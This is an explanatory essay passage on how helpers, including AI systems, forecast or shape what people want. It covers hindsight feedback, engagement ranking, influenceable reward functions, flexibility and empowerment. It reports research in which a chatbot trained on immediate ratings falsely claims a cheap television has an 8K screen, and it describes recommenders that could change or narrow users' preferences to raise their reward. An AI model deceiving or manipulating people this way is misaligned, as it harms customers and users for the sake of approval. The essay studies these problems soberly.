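In one conversation, the customer needed an 8K television and had three sets to choose from. Two had 8K screens and cost $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the $1,438 set would score 1, and buying the $1,860 set would score 1,438 / 1,860, or 0.77. The third set cost $1,010, and its description didn't give the resolution. A chatbot trained on foresight feedback said that the third set had an 8K screen, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended the $1,438 set.

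For the hindsight feedback, the customers learned whether their purchase met the requirement before they judged the chatbot. The table shows results for Llama-2-7b, a small model, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

During training on foresight feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. Since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, an average true utility of −0.71 means at least 71 per cent of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Results were similar with a different training method, where true utility was −0.51 after foresight feedback and 0.18 after hindsight feedback.

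The simulated outcomes didn't have to be very accurate. Liang and colleagues mostly used a much larger model to simulate them, but true utility still reached 0.12 when Llama-2-7b simulated them itself. A poor simulator makes mistakes, but the chatbot can't cause them by misleading the customer, so training doesn't reward it for misleading the customer.

They then had 200 people shop with chatbots based on Llama-3-8b, another small model. Half used a chatbot trained on foresight feedback and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 right after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

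| | Foresight-trained chatbot | Hindsight-trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings right after the decision were almost the same, so a shop that surveyed customers at the end of each chat would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

The experiment has several limits. Both chatbots ran on small models that are now old, and a language model did the rating during training. In all ten scenarios of a separate check, that model picked the same chatbot as most people, but matching the majority doesn't show that it can predict what one person prefers. The human shoppers were also buying imaginary products to meet requirements the researchers had given them.

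Hindsight feedback can also miss mistakes, because customers learn only about the product they bought. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had suitable ones at $770 and $950. The hindsight-trained chatbot said only the $950 machine was suitable. The customer bought it, which scores 0.81, and had no way to discover the cheaper one.

The method corrects false beliefs about outcomes, but it doesn't predict changes in taste. In Liang and colleagues' definitions, the user's preferences are the same before and after the purchase. They prove that a rater who sees more of what follows will judge more like someone who sees all of it, but they again assume that preferences stay fixed. A buyer may insist on an 8K television in January and by June care only about whether it is easy to use. To simulate her rating in June, the model would have to forecast that change. Liang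 and colleagues suggest adding models of individual users in future work, but digital twins have so far been poor at predicting how one person differs from another on new questions.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies can learn from users' behaviour without asking them for ratings. Many rank posts by engagement, which means they predict which posts a user will click on, reply to or spend time reading, and show those first.

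*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, the study collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users read both sets, mixed in random order, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

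Overall, they liked the engagement-ranked tweets very slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets chosen by the ranking less, by 0.18 standard deviations. This difference is also small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a political tweet chosen by the ranking would be rated higher than one from the latest tweets about 45 per cent of the time.

The content differed more. Users judged the people who wrote the engagement-ranked tweets to be angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and by 0.75 for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. However, the ranking hardly increased how much users said they wanted the tweets.

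The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many of them.

Someone defending the ranking could say that clicks are better evidence of what people want than survey answers are. A man may tell a researcher that he wants foreign news because he would like to be someone who reads it, then spend the evening reading about celebrity divorces. He gave up an evening for the divorces, while his survey answer required no sacrifice. On this view, clicks reveal the wants people won't admit to in surveys as well as those they will.

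This is probably true of some people and some subjects, but a result from Milli and colleagues doesn't fit it well. They re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person had said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. If people had answered mainly to look good, they would presumably have rejected those too.

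The defence also assumes that people want whatever they keep consuming. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) questions this with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. He may be giving in to temptation, like the earlier man with the dessert, and hoping that the host will move the bowl. The paper also cites experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some were happier.

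Their model divides a user into an impulsive part and a forward-looking part. It has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a post to the forward-looking part.
- W is what she could have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each post, that her forward-looking part still wants more.
- p is the probability that a post makes her impulsive part go straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

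She reads 1/(1 − q) posts on average before she has had enough, and gains v − W from each. She then reads another p/(1 − p) on impulse, and loses W on each. So, on average,

length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app. The table uses invented values of v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness (p) | Posts per visit | Benefit to her |
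|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 9/10 | Doesn't visit | 0 |

As posts become more moreish, a user's visits get longer and do her less good, until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only the moreishness, the setting that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with no benefit.

A long visit can also be a good sign. If p is 0 but q rises to 0.9 because the posts hold her interest for longer, she also reads 10 posts, and her benefit is 10. A company that knows only that the average visit is 10 posts can't tell whether it is doing her a lot of good or none.

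Moreish posts may also be more enjoyable. Suppose every increase of 0.1 in p raises the average value of a post by 0.08. Her benefit then rises from 5 to a peak of 6 when p is 0.5, and falls to zero when p is about 0.9. The visits keep getting longer as p rises, even after she has stopped benefiting.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the forward-looking part's wants as the person's real wants. A defender of clicks could reject this judgement about which wants count, and nothing in the model would prove them wrong. Both sides can still learn from whether people come back, because in the model the forward-looking part decides whether to open the app. A return is therefore better evidence of a benefit than a long visit. But the model also assumes that people correctly predict the average benefit of a visit. Someone who overestimates it, or who opens the app out of habit, may keep returning even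 if they would be better off staying away.

### When an AI system can change the person

The shopper's requirement and the app user's two sets of wants all stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when an AI system can change what people want. In one example, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant might also have learned that calming her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well, and its reassurance could leave her happily eating badly.

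Their model extends the Markov decision process, a standard description of decisions made step by step. At each step, the system takes an action, a, in a state of the world, s. The person has a cognitive state, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. A reward function, R_θ, gives the score that a person in that cognitive state would assign to the action. The action can change the world, the person or both. Two versions of the same person may score an action differently, so the designer has to decide which version's score counts.

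In their simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a believer, or keeps him one. If the system leaves him alone, he goes back to how he was. These are his scores for a single step:

| | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose there are three steps, and the system either always leaves Bob alone or always shows him the theories. If it shows them, Bob is his present self at the first step and believes them at the next two. The totals depend on which self's wants we count.

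| Judged by | Always leave him alone | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| His initial wants | 30 | −300 |
| His wants at each step | 30 | 100 |
| His final wants | 30 | 300 |

If Bob's wants at each step count, the system scores higher by changing him than by serving him as he is, unless there are only one or two steps. Changing him loses 100 once and then gains 100 at every later step, while leaving him alone gains at most 10 per step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for systems that can permanently change a person from one state to another. If the changed person can be kept more satisfied on average than the unchanged one, the best policy over a long enough period always involves changing them.

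Final wants are an even worse guide in this example. Changing Bob scores better even with a single step, because once he is a believer, he gives 100 to the action that converted him.

Judging the system by Bob's initial wants protects him only because he doesn't want the theories at the start. If he were already a believer, the system would score best by keeping him one. If he began to doubt the theories, it would show him more of them to restore his belief. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

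Serving someone's initial wants can also make them miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial wants would push him to become a poet and remain one, even though it made him unhappy.

Carroll and colleagues match these standards to existing training methods. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over many visits is close to judging by the user's wants at each step, because each click depends on what the user wants at the time. They compare RLHF to judging by final wants, because raters assess answers they have already read. However, Liang and colleagues found that raters still have to predict the consequences of those answers.

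This also suggests a weakness in hindsight feedback. Delaying the rating would expose a chatbot that lied about an 8K screen. But if the chatbot had persuaded a customer to care about resolution when she hadn't before, she might rate her expensive television highly a year later. The longer the rating is delayed, the more it reflects her changed preferences.

We can't tell from the numbers alone which standard is right. Carroll and colleagues use the same scores for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. Her AI personal trainer can leave her alone, which she prefers while tired, or nudge her to exercise. Once energised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people would think the trainer should nudge Diana but the other system should leave Bob alone, although the two cases are mathematically identical.

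Unlike Diana, Bob probably comes to want the theories because he believes false things. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief shouldn't usually count as a change in what someone wants, and mention judging actions by what a person would want with correct beliefs. That would help Bob, but someone would have to decide which beliefs are correct, and would need more than Bob's behaviour to separate his beliefs from his tastes. This approach wouldn't settle Diana's case, since she knows just as much about exercise when she is tired.

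### Choosing for earlier and later selves

People face the same conflict without any AI system. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Aneri, who can become either a police officer or a conservation officer. She would find police work frustrating now because it leaves little room for self-direction. But she expects the training to make her value conformity more, and police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her today. Her present wants favour conservation work, but police work is slightly better if she judges each job by the wants she would have while doing it.

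Sometimes people will regret whichever option they choose, so they can't decide by predicting their final wants, even perfectly. Cheragh, for example, is deciding whether to write a novel that would meet her present literary standards. If she writes it, her standards will rise, and she will think the book poor and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

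Pettigrew weighs a person's past, present and future values as if she were choosing for a group of selves. He gives his reasons in a short Open for Debate piece, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021). Future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them. Past selves may deserve some if their sacrifices put her where she is now. The present self may count for a bit more than the others. These reasons still leave a wide range of possible weights.

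The range matters a lot for Bob. Over three steps, always showing him the theories scores −300 by his present wants and 300 by the believer's. Leaving him alone scores 30, and he never becomes a believer who could object. Showing him the theories therefore scores higher if the believer's wants get more than 55 per cent of the weight, and they get two thirds if all three steps count equally.

Most people would probably say that this is the wrong answer for Bob, and that the system had no right to create the believer. Pettigrew writes about people who make decisions for themselves. Aneri can speak for her later selves because she will become them, and she knows what the police training may do to her. A company that runs a recommender system has no such claim to speak for Bob's later selves, and Bob may not know that the system is changing him.

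Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each one either allows influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious standard permits a policy only if every version of the person that could arise rates it at least as highly as being left alone. This protects Bob, but it also means Diana's trainer could never nudge her, because she would object when tired.

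### Making people easier to predict

The woman booking the holiday could spend the year talking her friend out of wanting the sea, instead of forecasting whether he will prefer the mountains or the sea in July. Anyone who judged her only by his satisfaction in July couldn't tell whether she had understood his preference or changed it.

A predictor can gain accuracy in similar ways. Suppose an app has 100 users. It predicts 60 of them correctly 90 per cent of the time and the other 40 only 60 per cent of the time, for an overall accuracy of 78 per cent. If 30 of those 40 get annoyed and leave, accuracy rises to about 86 per cent, even though the app is no better at predicting any individual user.

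It could also change the users who stay. If a man is equally likely to pick jazz or folk music each evening, nobody can predict his choice correctly more than half the time. If the app keeps recommending jazz until he picks it nine evenings out of ten, a prediction of jazz every evening will be right 90 per cent of the time. Accuracy has risen because his taste has narrowed, but it looks as if the app understands him better.

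*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes both possibilities, and distinguishes incentives that exist from those a learning system can discover. If some users are easier to predict than others, a system can raise its prediction score by driving away the rest. But a system that learns only from its next prediction is not rewarded for changing who uses the app later, so it does not discover this incentive.

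A system that considers only the next step can still influence people, though. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which wins a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A system that looks further ahead can account for the lost trust, which they report is partly why YouTube explored longer planning. But such a system also has more ways to change people and more time to benefit from doing so.

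It can also be hard to tell what time horizon a system is optimized for. Suppose engineers build two versions of a feed to predict only the next click, run both for three months, and keep the one whose users click more by the end. If one version happened to narrow its users' tastes and make them click more often, the engineers would unknowingly select it for that effect.

These arguments show that a system could gain by changing people, but they don't show how often deployed systems do so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* uses extremely simple artificial environments so that researchers can be confident a system will act on any incentive it can discover. Carroll and colleagues' examples are also simple and invented.

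Evidence from real feeds is mixed. Milli and colleagues found that people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents after reading tweets from the engagement ranking than after reading the latest tweets. They asked people right after each tweet, so the feeling may not have lasted. They cite a study by Guess and colleagues, which found that the Facebook and Instagram rankings had no significant effect on hostility towards the other side when measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. That experiment couldn't detect slower effects on everyone, such as writers learning to post angrier material because it spreads further.

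Users also sometimes choose for themselves what a recommendation system seems to have led them to. Later studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that viewers of extreme YouTube videos often arrived through subscriptions or links from other sites, rather than being led there step by step by YouTube's recommendations, as many people had suspected.

Hostility and predictability are different, and a feed could narrow someone's taste in music without affecting their politics. To test whether a feed makes people more predictable, researchers could randomly assign them to an engagement-ranked or chronological feed for a year. At the start and end, everyone would choose from the same varied set of posts, and the researchers would measure how well a simple rule based on each person's earlier choices predicted the later ones. Using the same rule for both groups would keep the researchers from mistaking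 a better algorithm for more predictable people. If the engagement group became easier to predict than the chronological group, the feed probably changed what they chose.

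## Ways of helping people that need less forecasting

A helper who can't tell what someone will want may still be able to reduce the harm from a wrong guess. The woman planning the holiday could wait until July to choose, book a trip that her friend can exchange for another, or help him keep the week free and let him decide.

### What it is worth to keep options open

The economist Tjalling Koopmans made an early attempt to express this idea mathematically in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962). He described it, in the proceedings of a *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, as "a present preference for flexibility in future preferences". Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, turned it into a theorem about how people value sets of options from which they will later choose one.

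Someone who knows what she will want can value a set by its best member. If she will want the mountains, a choice between the mountains and the sea is worth exactly as much to her as the mountains alone. Someone unsure of her tastes may prefer having both to having either one. Kreps showed that such choices fit a simple formula if they are consistent and meet two further conditions:

- Adding an option never makes a set worse.
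- If adding an option to a set doesn't improve it, adding the same option to a larger version of that set doesn't improve it either.

The value of a set x is then

V(x) = Σ over tastes s of the maximum over a in x of U(a, s)

Here s is a taste the person might turn out to have, and U(a, s) is the value of option a under that taste, multiplied by the chance of having it. The person takes the best option under each taste and adds up their values.

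In the earlier holiday example, the two trips were worth 10 and 6, with a 0.4 chance that the values would swap. The mountains alone were worth 8.4 on average. With both trips available, the average rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10. The woman should therefore pay any price below 1.6 to keep both open, and a perfect forecast would be worth the same to her. The whole gain comes from the 40 per cent of cases in which he switches and is 4 points better off. A third trip worth 5 under either taste would add nothing.

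People with projection bias undervalue flexibility because they underestimate how much their tastes may change. Suppose the friend gives his present tastes a weight of 0.4, roughly what the snack experiment suggested. When he imagines the swap, he values the sea at 8.4 and the mountains at 7.6, a difference of 0.8 instead of 4. He would then value keeping both trips open at only 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, a fifth of what it is worth.

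Kreps's first condition also rules out temptation, which might lead the friend who gave up smoking to prefer a hotel without a smoking terrace to the same hotel with one. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends the model to allow this preference for commitment. It also shows that if people choose among a richer range of options, their choices between sets point to an essentially unique list of future tastes. A helper could in principle use those choices to learn which changes someone is preparing for, but not which changes will surprise them.

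### Asking again later

Putting off a choice helps only if someone then finds out what the person wants. AI researchers use assistance games, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, to study assistants that learn this. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes an assistance game as a person and an assistant working together to maximise a reward function that only the person knows. The assistant starts out unsure what that function is and treats what the person says and does as evidence. It has a reason to ask a question whenever the answer is likely enough to change what it does.

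Suppose the friend loses half a point from the annoyance of being asked a question. If the chance q that his ranking has reversed is at most one half, a correct answer is worth 4q points, so the assistant should ask when q is above 12.5 per cent.

In the basic assistance game, the reward function is fixed, so an assistant that has worked it out never needs to ask again. If tastes can change, it should grow less confident over time. In the table, the friend's ranking is assumed to have a 5 per cent chance of reversing each month.

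| Months since he last answered | Chance his ranking is now different | Value of asking again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 9.5% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 13.6% | 0.54 |
| 6 | 23.4% | 0.94 |
| 12 | 35.9% | 1.44 |

With these invented figures, an assistant about to book could rely on a two-month-old answer but should check a three-month-old one.

He may also answer wrongly. If he does so 10 per cent of the time, acting on his answers yields an average of 9.6 instead of 10. In the original example, if he were wrong 40 per cent of the time, the average would be 8.4, and the woman might as well book the mountains without asking.

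An assistant that decides when to ask can also influence the answer, even if it then does what the person says. If Diana's AI trainer asks about exercise in the morning, she may agree to a run that she would refuse on her sofa in the evening.

Frequent questions are also a nuisance. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that clarifying questions interrupt people and can make an assistant burdensome to work with.

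A person who knows exactly what she wants may still give a misleading answer when asked for her goal, because she has to guess how the assistant will act on it. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a woman who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. She expects good tea, but the robot uses the nearest leaves, which are stale. She knew what she liked but didn't foresee that the robot might make tea that way.

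Asking "Is that all you want?" wouldn't help much. She would never think to add that the tea should contain water, and for the same reason she may not think to mention the leaves. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose using any instructions she gives as a clue, even if the robot can't follow them. Suppose she tells the robot to fetch a ladder, climb it, take down the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, but it can work out that she expects the kitchen to end up with tea made from good leaves and a ladder by the cupboard.

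If her plan would achieve what she wants in the world as she imagines it, her real goal must be some part of that picture. A robot that could bring about the whole picture another way wouldn't need to ask her anything. Otherwise, it can ask about the parts it can't achieve, such as whether it matters that the robot uses a ladder. This keeps questions few, but the robot needs an accurate account of what she believes about the robot, so it replaces some forecasting of her wants with forecasting of her beliefs.

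### Leaving people able to act

An assistant might avoid guessing the goal at all, and simply make it easier for the person to reach whatever they turn out to want. Researchers have built such assistants around a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much control someone has over what happens next. Du and colleagues define the empowerment of a situation s as

E(s) = maximum of I(A; S | s)

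A is a sequence of the person's actions, and S is the state of the world afterward. I is the mutual information between A and S, which is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions.

If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Someone who can choose among four rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Someone whom a machine puts in one of four rooms at random has zero bits, because their actions don't affect where they end up. In Du and colleagues' illustration, a robot controls four doors and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to guess the person's goal gets it wrong and opens door B. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening the other two wouldn't increase the person's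 empowerment, since one is too small for them and the other leads to the same place as C.

One experiment tested the idea in a grid where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person and an assistant could move the blocks. Some assistants tried to infer the person's goal from his movements, while others maximised his empowerment. These are the results of 100 trials with the person starting in the middle of the grid.

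| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when he did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistant that inferred goals failed when it put a block on top of the person's real goal. The person then waited beside the block, and because he had stopped moving, the assistant learned nothing more about what he wanted. The empowerment assistant never made this mistake, but it was slower than an assistant that knew the likely goals, so a good forecast is still better than flexibility when one is available.

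Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult spacecraft-landing game, with a software copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one that also received a bonus for empowerment. The second copilot had learned to steady the craft, which helps wherever the player wants to land. If the bonus was too large, though, the copilot took over and hovered, because landing would have limited where the craft could go next.

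The bonus was a rough estimate of empowerment, based on how far apart random manoeuvres would leave the craft. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for more complicated settings. The method measures "effective empowerment", the control a person exerts given how they actually behave, instead of the most control they could have. In a version of the grid with more blocks, the method of Du and colleagues did worse than an assistant that moved at random, while the new method did much better. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored 91 with the new assistant, 69 with a random one and 39 with one that tried to infer rewards.

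Myers and colleagues also proved that greater effective empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum of a person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person can reach every state and that every possible pattern of goals is equally likely. Because the average covers everything anyone might want, someone who wants one unusual thing may gain nothing.

Empowerment can conflict with what someone wants. For example, having a child limits where a couple can go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from becoming parents. People often give up options on purpose when they marry, buy a house or spend ten years learning the cello. An assistant that only protected options would hinder these choices, like the copilot that hovers.

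Ellis and colleagues applied the approach to language models that help programmers. Their method cuts an existing program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the following text is. The assistant learns to write only the predictable part. Suppose the probabilities of the next four pieces of text are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The first three together have a probability of about 0.65, and all four about 0.19. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant would write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

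In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and participants accepted a larger share of them and later deleted less of what they had accepted. This evidence is modest, but it comes from real users doing something close to ordinary work. The assistant still makes forecasts, but it uses them to find the points where it should leave the decision to the user, which requires only that it can detect when its forecasts are uncertain. A programmer with very unusual aims could still get confident suggestions that don't suit her.

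Protecting one person's options can take away someone else's. If an assistant holds three meeting rooms so that a manager can choose between them later, her colleagues have fewer available. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in small simulated grids with a user, an assistant and a bystander. They generated 100 layouts for each type of assistant and counted how often the bystander had less control than with an assistant that acted at random.

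| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two aims in the top two rows could be due to chance. In the bottom row, the assistant that inferred goals often froze the bystander when he moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect it treated his movements as interference. The empowerment assistant expected him to move randomly, so it had less reason to stop him.

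The comparison with a random assistant makes some of these cases look worse than they are. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left it there because moving it didn't help the user. A random assistant might have freed him by chance, but with no assistant he would have stayed trapped.

In a further test, the assistant gave equal weight to the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This version increased the bystander's control in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, and had no clear effect in the rest. But the user reached far fewer of her goals. Although the assistant doesn't have to know what either person wants, its designer still has to decide how much each person's freedom counts.

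### Trials, cooling-off periods and defaults that expire

People can keep a commitment small or temporary without an AI system. If the friend's trial weekend of walking indicates the right holiday 80 per cent of the time, following it yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 on average. The trial is therefore worth up to 0.8, half as much as keeping both trips open until July. It would be worth less if the holiday week differed from the weekend in an important way, or if his tastes changed again afterwards.

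A cooling-off period lets someone commit and then withdraw. The shopper in an earlier example paid £110 for a tent on a sunny day because she expected £120 of enjoyment from it. If she has two weeks to return it, she can reconsider on a day of average weather, when she will value it at £100. She should then send it back if doing so costs her less than £10. The period must be long enough for the buyer's state to change. Someone who buys a convertible in May won't learn within two weeks how he will feel about it in November.

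A default can be set to expire unless the person renews it. Alice, who told her assistant to refuse requests for unhealthy food, could have that instruction lapse after three months so that her earlier decision doesn't bind her indefinitely. An expiry date would work poorly for an advance directive, because a patient might lose the ability to renew it, and her relatives would again have to guess what she wanted. A review date would prompt her to reconsider while keeping the old directive in force.

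### Whether people are happier when they can change their minds

Besides expense and annoyance, flexibility has another drawback. Wilson and Gilbert pointed out that people are often happier with choices they can't reverse. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught Harvard students to print photographs, then asked each to keep one of two favourite prints and give up the other. Some had to decide for good, while others had a few days to swap. About two days later, those who had made a final choice had come to prefer their own print more strongly than those who could still swap did. Other students, asked to predict their feelings, expected no difference.

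Students who knew their choice was final may have chosen more carefully, so Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment in which people picked one of two art posters before learning whether they could exchange it. Fifteen minutes later, people who could not exchange their poster ranked it about 0.7 places higher than before, while the ranking hardly changed for people who could. When 89 other students read descriptions of both versions, 66 per cent said they would rather be in the one that allowed exchanges.

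Later work supports this. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility*, a 2016 review, reports that previous research had "unequivocally" found less satisfaction and more regret after reversible decisions. In *Keeping one's options open*, people who could still change a decision kept it on their minds and had less working memory for other things. The three studies in *Reversible decisions* (2013) found that a final choice brings to mind the good points of the chosen option and the bad points of the rejected ones.

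These results are weaker evidence against flexibility than they first seem. Only 25 people reported their feelings in the main analysis of the photography experiment, and 29 in the poster experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The options were also close in value. Each person chose between the posters they had ranked third and fourth out of nine, and few people have much to gain by exchanging one for the other.

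Gilbert and Ebert also left out the one student who did swap her photograph. That makes sense in a study of how people come to like what they keep, but in Kreps's formula, all the value of flexibility comes from people who switch. If switchers gained 4 points each and flexibility made everyone 1 point less happy with their choice, flexibility would be worthwhile on average if 40 people in 100 switched, but not if only 2 did.

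The experiments tested choices that people had made and could undo, whereas Kreps's model is about choices they haven't made yet. The friend who waits until July and then books a trip he can't cancel could know his tastes when he chooses and still get the satisfaction of a final decision, though he might have the holiday on his mind all spring. In the photography study, the difference in liking also seemed to last after the chance to swap had gone, so someone who chooses early but keeps the option to change may remain less satisfied even after that option expires.

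Gilbert and Ebert themselves think changeable decisions can be better when people know little about an option beforehand and could make a dreadful mistake, as with a job, a home or a marriage. Some people also seem to know that flexibility doesn't suit them. According to APS's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset*, a 2015 study by Shiner found that most people preferred reversible decisions, especially "maximizers", who look for the best possible option. But some of the most extreme maximizers preferred final decisions, to cope with their anxiety about choosing.

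### What still needs a forecast

Some choices can't wait. Doctors have to give a clot-dissolving drug within hours of a stroke, and someone who puts off having children for long enough has in effect decided not to have them. In such cases people have to act on the best forecast they have. Waiting can also delay the benefit. A couple who rent for ten years in case they tire of a town may never tire of it, and will have gone all that time without the garden they wanted.

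Keeping many options open can be worse than keeping a few. The psychologist Geir Kirkebøen told Science Norway that people tend to be more satisfied with a given bottle of wine if they chose it from 3 bottles than from 100, because they have turned down fewer others. Each extra option also needs planning. To keep two holidays open, the woman has to find two hotels, two sets of trains and two cancellation deadlines. She is doing more planning so that she can do less forecasting, which helps only if she finds planning easier.

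She can't hold a room in every resort, so she also has to choose which options to keep open, based on what she thinks her friend might want. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that by July he would rather stay at home, which would then be worth 10 to him, while either trip would be worth 4. With both trips open, he can expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, and the right to cancel would add 0.6. She won't pay for that right if it never occurs to her that he might want to stay at home.

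Empowerment counts every reachable state equally, so a door into a broom cupboard counts as much as a door into the garden. This avoids the question of which states people want to reach. Anyone who gives priority to keeping the garden accessible is already forecasting what people want, but this forecast is easier than the original one. The woman needs only a list of what her friend might plausibly want, and he can choose from it when the time comes.
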